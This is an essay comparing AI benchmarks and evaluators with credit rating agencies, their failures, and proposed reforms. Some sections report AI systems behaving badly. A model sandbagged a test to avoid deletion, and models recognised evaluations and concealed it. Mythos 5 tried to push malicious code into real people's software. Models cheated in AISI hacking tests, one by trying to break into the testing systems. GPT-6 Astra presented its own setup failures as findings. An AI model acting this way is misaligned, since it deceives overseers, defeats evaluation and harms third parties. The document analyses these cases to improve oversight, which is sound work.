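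Researchers have therefore often compared benchmarks with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does this with the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Models should do about equally well on two benchmarks meant to measure the same ability, and their results should differ more if the benchmarks are meant to measure different ones. Checking for this pattern can expose a badly designed benchmark. But two benchmarks can agree perfectly and both be poor guides to how well a model would do a job, for instance if they use short questions and the job takes a week.

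*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests, describes the relationship between academic scores and practical usefulness as "relatively unmapped". A model that is good at most things will probably do well on both the test and the job, so the test may seem to predict success even if a buyer could have learned as much from a general index. The study therefore looks for what a commonsense score adds to a measure of general ability. The choice of method also matters, since *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that tests of how scores fit together and tests of what they predict give conflicting results on whether economic benchmarks are valid.

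Epoch AI's trial of models on its own staff's work is closer to a real outcome. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models against the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. They still failed, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

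GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, but it made a basic mistake when it ran a pilot experiment. It gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style. It usually succeeded with simpler charts on the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the trial and now partly automates it.

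The trial suggests that high benchmark scores can greatly overstate how ready a model is for a job. It is weaker evidence on whether models that rank higher on benchmarks also do better at the job. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index when it came out and was one of the top two models in the trial, but a model picked at random from the six would have been in the top two a third of the time.

For dangerous abilities, there are even fewer outcomes to check. Engineers can estimate the risk of a nuclear accident by breaking it down into failures of known parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works badly for general-purpose AI because nobody can list in advance all the ways it might fail. A regulator also can't wait for catastrophes to learn whether 50% on a biology test was the right threshold.

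Because outcome data is lacking, an inflated AI benchmark score can go unnoticed for longer than an inflated credit rating. For ordinary work, buyers could supply much of the missing data by pooling their results.

### Who can repeat the test

Outsiders can also check an AI score more easily than a credit rating, because they can run the test again. A bank selling a CDO could use the agency's software to work out the rating in advance, but the buyer couldn't check it. With a public benchmark, someone buying an AI model can use the same questions and grading program as the developer.

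This is probably the biggest advantage AI benchmarks have over mortgage ratings. It helped Singh and colleagues, Epoch AI and OpenAI's own auditors find problems within months or a few years. Critics of CDO ratings mostly had to wait for the defaults.

The advantage is smaller before a model's release, when the developer decides who can test it. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing of its models, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). AISI did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release.

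### How long a scale lasts

John Moody's letter grades are more than a century old, while the Terminal-Bench team has released a new version of its benchmark about every four months. Replacing a benchmark quickly limits the harm it can do if it is bad, because developers have less time to exploit its quirks and lawmakers have less time to write rules that rely on it.

Benchmarks and models are also replaced too quickly for researchers to build a track record of how well scores predict outcomes. Standard & Poor's could compare its grades with defaults over 28 years. By the time researchers had followed a few hundred companies using models with known Terminal-Bench scores, both the test and the models would have been replaced.

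Indexes that combine many benchmarks may last longer than single benchmarks. Ho and colleagues designed their scale so that old tests could drop out and new ones could join without breaking the series. If a contract or law ever relies on an AI score for decades, it will more likely use an index like this than a single benchmark. The scale would still look familiar to users after the questions behind it had changed, so they might not notice if the new questions were worse.

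Evaluators can also run out of tasks that are hard enough. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to set an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't establish a limit. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends, mistakes it had seen the model make, and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

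METR was open about this. But once a test is too easy, the evaluator has to rely more on judgment and on the developer's own evidence. Rating agencies relied on both when they assessed complex securities, and those ratings were their worst.

### When a low score is worth more

Borrowers nearly always want a high rating. AI developers want high scores on tests that impress customers, but they may want low scores on tests where a high score can trigger legal duties.

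Suppose each percentage point on a benchmark brings a developer $1 million in sales, and a law requires $5 million of safety audits for any model that scores 60% or more. A developer whose model could score 62% would earn $2 million more by scoring 59%, since it would lose $3 million in sales but avoid the audits. If the model could score 70%, the developer would do better to accept the audits. Only models that could score 60% to 63% would cluster at 59%.

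In this example the two incentives partly restrain each other, because customers and the regulator see the same published score. A developer that advertises a high score also gives the European Commission evidence that its model belongs in the class with extra duties. This restraint disappears when customers and regulators rely on different tests. It is also weak for tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, because few developers would advertise a high score on them.

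A score that is too low is harder to detect than one that is too high. A model that solves a difficult problem without cheating has shown that it can. When a model fails, the evaluator has to work out whether the problem was too hard, the test was badly set up, the developer made little effort to get the best from the model, or the model deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes a model that worked out the right answers but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although no one had told it to protect itself.

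A preference for low readings can also affect how people interpret the result of an honest test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached one of the company's thresholds for autonomous AI, citing METR's estimate that AI was already making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the second biology threshold, but wanted to know what result would have changed the decision. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts who used the model would have needed 15 working days to match their results without it, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a published cut-off, outsiders can't tell how close these results were to the threshold.

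The disagreement isn't evidence that Anthropic chose the less burdensome answer. OpenAI chose the more burdensome one for GPT-6 Astra, treating it as possibly Critical before the evidence was complete and accepting the resulting delays. A developer may do this out of caution, or because it expects regulators and the public to punish a mistake severely.

The history of credit ratings is almost entirely about ratings that were too high, so it offers little guidance on tests of dangerous abilities, where AI developers may benefit from low scores. Europe's car makers are a better precedent, since they declared higher emissions than they had measured when that promised them a looser target. The incentive to score low makes the problem worse for these AI tests than for credit ratings.

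### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a bond, an AI model can suspect that it is being evaluated. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

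A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. Pupils know when they are taking an exam, and their marks can still show what they have learned. Most capability scores are probably still reliable for the same reason, as long as the model tries its best. The problem is greater for tests of behaviour, because a model that acts well when observed may act differently when it isn't.

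Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1% of cases when it suspects it is being tested and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the evaluator's cases, the evaluator will measure a rate of about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 20% of cases in ordinary use, the real rate there will be 8.2%, about six times as high. The evaluator could look only at the cases in which the model didn't suspect a test, but a test of 1,000 cases would contain just 40 of them, and they might be unusual in other ways.

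The size of this effect in real models is largely unknown. Anthropic used a second AI model to examine readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity, taken during Anthropic's behavioural tests. In 43% of the test records, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimated how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

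Asking a model whether it has recognized an evaluation is not reliable. IAPS cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognized an evaluation.

Anthropic and AISI have already disagreed about how to interpret a good test result. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software belonging to real people unconnected with the test. Newer models behaved better in later experiments. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being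 evaluated.

Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. Mythos 5 attacked targets that it often reasoned were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model's justifications for this belief were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that real people would be harmed. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that it thinks the situation is a simulation.

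A model can also raise its own score by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating in its hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. In one test that a setup error had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's testing systems. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute reads its test records by hand so that cheating doesn't inflate its published results, but an evaluator may not have time to do this before a launch.

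A model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. The closest precedent is Volkswagen's emissions software, but engineers wrote that on purpose, and investigators could find it in the code. This risk of unintended differences makes the AI case worse than credit ratings, mainly for tests meant to reassure people.

### What would correspond to the losses of 2008?

Wrong ratings did so much damage in 2008 because many institutions had borrowed to buy securities with the same faulty rating. Suppose ten banks each own $100 billion of AAA mortgage bonds, bought with $5 billion of their own money and $95 billion of loans. If the bonds prove riskier than their rating implied and fall by 6%, each bank loses $6 billion, which is more than it put in. They all need to sell at once, which pushes the price down further. If only one bank held these bonds, the other nine could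 buy them.

Unlike credit ratings, AI benchmark scores don't affect how much capital rules let a bank borrow. An investor who buys AI shares with savings can lose that money without causing a lender to fail. If investors borrowed heavily against companies whose value depended on benchmark scores, the danger would be closer to that of 2008, though they could also look at the companies' revenue and customer numbers.

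Buyers of AI can also consult more than one ranking. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index. The research firm SemiAnalysis had just released GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, placed Astra first on that benchmark but found the model poor at software engineering.

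Evaluators disagree partly because they choose to count different things. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports, for example, that GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's overall index by two points at its launch. The model set a record in mathematics but was three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Investors in CDOs saw only two matching AAA ratings, but a buyer of an AI model can see these differences and ask which evaluator's tasks are most like its own.

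The evaluators share some benchmarks, so they are not fully independent. The effect of one bad test can still be small. For example, Terminal-Bench counts for a tenth of Artificial Analysis' index, so a ten-point error on it would move the index by one point.

In AI, the models are more concentrated than the evaluators. Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis disagreed about which model was best, but a buyer who followed any of them would have considered Astra. If 1,000 companies are split equally among three leading models, a hidden flaw in one model could disrupt about 333 of them on the same day. Switching to another developer might not help, since Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour similar to Mythos 5's in models from several companies. Even an accurate score would have contributed to the losses by steering so many buyers to the same few products.

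The worst failure of an AI evaluation might not require many parties to rely on the same test. An inflated bond rating mostly hurts people with some financial connection to the bond, but if a developer releases a dangerous model because of one falsely reassuring test, the model can harm people who never used it or saw its score.

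## Which remedies have worked, and what is proposed for AI?

After the financial crisis, the US Congress tried several remedies for bad credit ratings in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Act required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings, made rating agencies easier to sue, and changed what companies could tell them in confidence. It also required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to consider taking the choice of rating agency away from banks. Many proposals for AI evaluation resemble one of these reforms.

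### Taking ratings out of the rules

Section 939A of the Act targeted the regulatory licence. Thomas McGuire, an executive at Moody's, had said in 1995 that once governments used ratings as a regulatory tool, issuers paid for "a license from a government" instead of credibility with investors.

*Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (Soroushian 2016), a brief from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, quotes McGuire and describes evidence for this view. In 2002 regulators reduced the capital banks had to hold against highly rated bonds backed by commercial mortgages. The economists Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace found that these bonds then rose in price relative to similar corporate bonds, while lower-rated ones did not. Rating agencies also began to upgrade commercial mortgage bonds much faster than bonds backed by home loans, whose capital rules hadn't changed.

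Regulators used three methods to replace ratings.

| Replacement | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written definition | A bank argues that a borrower has "adequate capacity" to repay, and its regulator can disagree | Banks gain by describing their assets as safe |
| Formula | The regulator sets capital using facts about the security, such as its share of overdue loans | The formula can miss risks, and banks can learn to exploit it |
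| Another organisation's assessment | The regulator uses a public body's risk classes or hires a company to model losses | The organisation may measure something else or have its own interests |

Definitions are less precise than ratings. An earlier set of international bank rules sorted corporate bonds into four levels of risk, but the American version of the next set had only one, so a bank got no regulatory benefit from choosing a safer bond. The formula for mortgage securities raises capital requirements only after borrowers have missed payments. For government debt, regulators used country risk classes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which warns that the classes don't measure the risk that a government will default.

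State insurance regulators had made a more radical change for mortgage bonds. They hired PIMCO in 2009 and BlackRock in 2010 to estimate losses under scenarios the regulators chose. Insurers could no longer shop for a better rating on these bonds. Both companies also manage investments, so Soroushian advises regulators to check that such firms don't use what they learn from this work in their other business.

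The federal reform was slow. The SEC took its final step in June 2023, 13 years after the Act (Lizarraga, 2023, *Ending SEC Reliance on Credit Ratings*). De Pascalis (2016), in *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors’ over-reliance*, attributes the reform's shape partly to the difficulty of finding a valid alternative that everyone would accept.

There is some evidence that it worked. Before the crisis, a downgrade from investment grade to junk moved a bond's price more than other downgrades did. *The Rules of the Rating Game* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2018) found that this extra effect almost disappeared after Dodd-Frank, as one would expect if fewer rules depended on the cut-off. But the paper's data end in 2014, when the reform was unfinished, and other things had changed since the crisis. State insurance rules kept using ratings for most other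 bonds, and the market for generous private ratings grew there.

AI regulators already use similar methods. The EU uses both a definition, "high-impact capabilities", and a formula, its compute threshold. Brundage and colleagues point out that the formula is getting out of date because developers now improve models with more reinforcement learning and more computing power at the time of use, as well as larger initial training runs.

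### Making raters liable

Dodd-Frank let investors sue a credit rating agency that had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a security properly. This could make agencies more careful, but it could also make them give lower ratings regardless of the evidence, since investors are much more likely to sue over a rating that was too high.

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, 2014) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act, using data from 2006 to 2012. Other things being equal, the odds that a bond had a junk rating rose by 19%. The odds of a "false warning", meaning a junk rating on a bond that didn't default within a year, rose by 84%. This definition is harsh, because most junk bonds don't default in any given year, and fewer default when the economy is recovering.

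The study's other measure was how far prices fell after a downgrade. If investors think an agency is downgrading companies just to protect itself, they should react less. Dimitrov and colleagues found a weaker reaction after the Act, but Jankowitsch and colleagues found a stronger one for most companies.

| Bonds | Average price fall after a downgrade, before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
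| Corporate bonds (Dimitrov and colleagues) | 1.02% | 0.65% |
| Non-financial companies (Jankowitsch and colleagues) | 0.70% | 1.10% |
| Financial companies (Jankowitsch and colleagues) | 0.45% | 0.24% |

The choice of years may explain much of the disagreement. Dimitrov and colleagues' "before" period includes the financial crisis, when Jankowitsch and colleagues found the strongest reactions. Jankowitsch and colleagues' "before" period covers only the years up to the crisis, and their later data run two years longer. Their results for financial companies, however, still look bad for the reform. Liability seems to have helped least with these companies, even though they are harder to assess and investors therefore had the greatest need for careful ratings.

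Both studies found that the agencies became more cautious. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies’ Reliance* (2022) found that they waited for more quarters of good accounts before upgrading a company. This caution hurt borrowers. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar companies with no rating.

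An AI evaluator that could be sued only for missing a danger would have a reason to be too cautious. It could protect itself by reporting that a model might be dangerous whenever the evidence was unclear, and regulators would learn less from its warnings.

### Disclosure and assigned raters

American companies that share important information with selected investors generally have to make it public. An exemption let them tell rating agencies bad news in confidence until Dodd-Frank ended it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) reports that companies then told the agencies less bad news and that downgrades became less timely. A law that made AI evaluators publish everything they saw inside a company could have a similar effect.

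Senator Al Franken proposed the most ambitious reform, in which a public body would choose the agency that rated each new mortgage security or similar product. The Senate passed his plan in May 2010, but it never took effect. The final law, in the U.S. Code (2010), required the SEC to adopt this system unless it found a better one. In December 2012, SEC staff compared the plan with two alternatives and recommended a roundtable discussion, according to the law firm Orrick. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) describes the outcome as a request for more research.

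Experience in finance therefore can't show whether assigned raters would have been more accurate. The best evidence is still the experiment in Gujarat, where random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together made pollution auditors much more honest.

### Other ways to pay AI evaluators

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having developers pay the organisations that audit them:

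- **A levy.** Every developer pays a small share of its revenue into a fund. A levy of 0.1% on companies with combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, more than most evaluators have now. An industry body or an independent organisation would spend the money.
- **A regulator's pool.** The regulator runs the fund itself and hires the auditors.
- **Insurers.** A company that insures a developer pays for an audit before it sets the price of the policy.
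- **Business customers.** Hospitals, banks and other users in high-stakes fields pay for audits of the models they use.

An insurer wants an accurate audit, but it cares only about losses its policy covers. If a policy pays up to $500 million and a model causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1% of the loss. A customer, such as a hospital, may wait if it expects another customer to pay for an audit and share the result, much as investors did when they could get ratings for free.

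Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these models, because they found little evidence on how well the models work. One clear advantage of levies and pools is that the developer no longer needs to be the auditor's customer. An industry body might still choose auditors that its largest members like.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a funding pool in more detail. Developers would pay compulsory fees to a fund administrator. Evaluators would bid for each job with a plan for what they would test and how. A committee would reject technically weak bids before comparing prices, and could rotate work among qualified bidders. The developer could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't choose the replacement.

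The administrator would pay for completed stages of the work, whatever the result. Evaluators would get no bonus for finding more failures, since a bonus would encourage them to exaggerate. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating evaluations, and neither the developer nor the original evaluator could block a repeat.

Kalkar and colleagues model their proposed fund on several existing ones, but these are better precedents for collecting money than for choosing evaluators. American public companies, for example, pay compulsory fees to the board that inspects their auditors, yet they still choose and pay the auditors themselves. Drug companies' fees help pay for the US government's reviews of new drugs, and a company can't look for a more lenient reviewer. Several of the paper's authors belong to organisations that evaluate AI, so they could gain from the fund.

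A good result would act as a regulatory licence if it brought the developer a legal benefit. Changing who pays for the evaluation does not create such a licence, but if one existed, paying evaluators from a pooled fund would make a good result harder for the developer to buy.

### Access and recusal

Changing how evaluators are paid doesn't help much if developers can still control what evaluators see. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks with a model before its release, and often have only days. Developers sometimes change a model during the evaluation, which can make the earlier results useless.

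Eight organisations, including METR, RAND and the non-profit Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. The same year, Conrad Stosz of Transluce and colleagues published conditions for independent evaluation, which Kalkar and colleagues draw on. Under these conditions, evaluators should be able to examine a system's intermediate states as well as its final answers. People should not take part if they or their immediate family own shares in the company being evaluated.

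Kalkar and colleagues would also ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, as American law does for many services by financial auditors. The Indian rating agencies' consulting business suggests that such a ban could matter. Brundage and colleagues also want people to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction.

These rules are easy to write, but they reduce the number of people who can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full time on safety evaluations of the most advanced models in early 2026, and many evaluators have close professional ties to developers. Recusal also addresses only the conflict created by an individual's shares, so an organisation may still depend on the developer's cooperation for future work.

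Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. This could solve much of the access problem, but it is voluntary, and Kalkar and colleagues already report tensions over what the evaluators can publish. Standards like these create a regulatory licence only if a law rewards developers for using an evaluator that meets them.

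### Licensed evaluators

An independent verification organisation is an expert body that a government licenses to check whether an AI system meets certain requirements. American states have begun to pass laws that provide for such bodies, and Kalkar and colleagues compare these laws.

California's law, passed in September 2026, creates an official designation for outside AI auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have a yearly outside audit by competent auditors who are financially independent of the developer. The Illinois requirement guarantees auditors some customers, but doesn't by itself make a favourable report more valuable than a critical one.

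Connecticut's pilot programme comes closer to a regulatory licence. The state can approve up to five organisations, and a company that passes a check by one of them can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. If the result lowered the company's expected legal costs, the company would have a reason to pay for the check even if it learned nothing from it, and to prefer the most lenient organisation. The effect may be small, because a court can give the result little weight.

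Kalkar and colleagues want findings to be "evidence, not verdicts", so that regulators, courts and buyers decide what follows from them. Each finding would apply only to one version of a system in one use. These limits are sensible, but people may ignore them in practice. American bankers treated the Comptroller's 1936 footnote on rating manuals as a ban even after he told them that ratings were only one consideration.

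The limits are also expensive, because leading developers release a new model about every two months and a strict rule would require many new evaluations. To protect confidential information, Kalkar and colleagues would limit the full report to the developer, the oversight body and, where the developer has to correct a problem, the relevant regulator or court. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, result and limitations. A developer couldn't pass by withholding necessary information, because the evaluator could report that it didn't have enough evidence.

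A draft federal bill from June 2026 would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would avoid the excessive caution that followed Dodd-Frank, but it would also remove one of the penalties for careless work, so the licensing body would have to do more to deter it.

### Private regulators that compete

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose giving private companies more power over regulation. A government would choose the outcomes it wanted, such as a low rate of accidents among self-driving cars. It would then license several private regulators, and each car company would have to hire one. The regulator would write detailed rules, monitor the company and fine it for violations. Car companies could switch regulators, so the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods.

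The government is supposed to stop the regulators from being lenient to win customers. It would measure the outcomes for each regulator's customers, and suspend or cancel the licence of any regulator that did badly. Hadfield and Clark expect this to be easier than supervising every AI company, since a government might have to oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 businesses.

A government can plausibly judge regulators by their accident records when accidents are common. Suppose two regulators each oversee cars that drive 100 million miles a year in similar conditions, and the first regulator's cars have 80 injury crashes while the second's have 150. The government has good evidence that something is wrong with the second regulator. But if two regulators test whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, both would probably have a record of no attacks, even if one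 did almost no work.

In one of their examples, biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark suggest that a group of experts license the testing companies and keep judging whether the companies' methods justify high confidence in a model. The government would then rely on the experts' opinion of the methods, without the record of outcomes that makes the proposal attractive in other fields.

This proposal would create a stronger regulatory licence than any of the others. Developers would need a private regulator's approval to do business, and they would choose and pay that regulator, as banks chose and paid rating agencies. Competition from Fitch seems to have made the older agencies' ratings worse.

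Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the risk and cite credit rating agencies as a cautionary example. They think the agencies failed because the law shielded them from liability and the government didn't supervise them. They also warn that there may be too few AI developers to support several regulators. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulators' customers.

### A crash-test institute for AI

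Frazier proposes a consortium that would test AI models and publish the results, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety does for cars. The consortium would have no power over developers and would depend on buyers, journalists and governments paying attention.

The institute has one of the best records of any evaluator, but it was founded by insurers who were already paying for car crashes, and AI has no comparable insurance market yet. Frazier suggests that the money could instead come from a trust funded by the largest developers, or from an arrangement like the one that funds the US consumer finance regulator through the central bank.

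Meta set up a trust to fund its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people can post. The trust initially received $130 million, intended to last six years, and its trustees must agree before a board member's contract ends early. Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still needs Meta to add money from time to time. A single large payment would give developers less influence, but might leave the consortium short of money as testing became more expensive.

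The consortium would not create a regulatory licence at first, because no law would reward a good result, but it might create one if it succeeded. Frazier hopes regulators would use its findings, and a trusted public rating would be an obvious choice for a lawmaker who needed a threshold.

### Repairing the tests

Better evaluators would still need tests that are hard to game. Private test sets are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. Dave and colleagues' simulation shows only that a private test can mislead if its questions measure something different. Real benchmarks with private questions have saturated as quickly as those with public questions.

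Private test questions may also reach a model's developer, because evaluators usually test the model on the developer's computers. Brundage and colleagues report that developers often won't promise not to train on these questions.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Wohnig and colleagues propose a partial solution. Before a test, its makers would publish hashes, which are short codes calculated from the questions and answers. Changing even one word would change the code. The makers would later publish a random selection of the questions, and anyone could check that these matched the codes. This can prove that nobody altered the questions, but not that the questions were good.

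Wohnig and colleagues would also replace a fixed share of the questions in every round and publish the retired ones for researchers. If a benchmark has 400 questions and replaces 100 every three months, each question lasts a year. Consecutive versions share 300 questions, so evaluators can compare scores across them. If each new question costs $2,000, the benchmark would cost $800,000 a year to maintain.

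Evidence from coding benchmarks supports using new questions. A 2024 study of two older benchmarks, cited by Ganhotra, found that models did much better on the problems most similar to their training data than on those least similar. Some of the gap may exist because familiar kinds of problem are easier. Some benchmarks already add new questions regularly, but they depend on small teams to keep doing so.

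Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with a record of how people had checked the tasks, which tasks they had removed, what unstated requirements the tests had, and how the makers had looked for leaks. If some tasks were more reliable than others, a second score would cover only the more reliable ones.

SWE-Bench Pro shows why the second score matters. The best result on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Solving every sound task would have earned only about 70%, so the best model must have received credit for at least a third of the broken ones. OpenAI didn't publish which tasks it judged broken, so nobody else could recalculate the scores.

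An audit trail costs money. OpenAI, for example, had five engineers review every task it had flagged. An audit trail can also help developers cheat. If a test secretly requires a certain function name, publishing that fact shows them how to pass. Benchmark makers could avoid this by fixing the task, or by publishing the details only when they retire it.

Disclosure may not change how people use a score. OpenAI and Anthropic have added notes about signs of memorisation to their coding results, but they continue to advertise the results.

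Using several measures makes it harder to raise the overall result by training for a single test. Wohnig and colleagues want separate scores for subjects such as mathematics and coding. But if developers can choose which scores to publish, extra measures give them more chances to look good. After Dodd-Frank, American bank regulators dealt with a similar problem by making each bank choose one of two formulas and apply it to all its securities.

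The rule for combining scores can matter as much as the tests. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each of four tests, and the results are independent, it has only about a 66% chance of passing all four but is almost certain to pass at least one. A contract that required only "good results on four benchmarks" would invite a dispute over whether the model had to pass all of them.

### A stable measure or a changing test

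Replacing questions protects a benchmark from gaming, but contracts and laws need a measure whose meaning stays the same. The parties to a short-term contract can name an exact version. In a longer one, they could convert the old threshold into a new one. If the old threshold was 60%, and models that scored 60% on the old version score about 35% on its replacement, the new threshold becomes 35%. But the conversion preserves any earlier inflation. If ten of those 60 points came from leaked answers, the new threshold will also be too low, even though the new questions are secret.

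A law could instead compare models with one another. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier model as one whose general performance is no more than a year behind the best. This definition still works if the benchmark changes, but a model could leave the regulated group because a competitor had made a better one, even though the first was still as dangerous. If progress slowed, last year's best score would be close to this year's, so very few models would qualify.

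Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings lapse when the model or its safeguards change. This would stop people from relying on outdated results, but a company that had built a product around the approved model would have to plan for losing that approval at short notice.

Every long-lasting rule needs someone who can change the test, the threshold or both. LIBOR's replacement was much harder to manipulate but measured something slightly different, and some borrowers and lenders gained from the change while others lost. Whoever updates an AI test will likewise decide which developers have to pay for audits and which lose contracts, so developers will have a reason to influence that person as well as the score.
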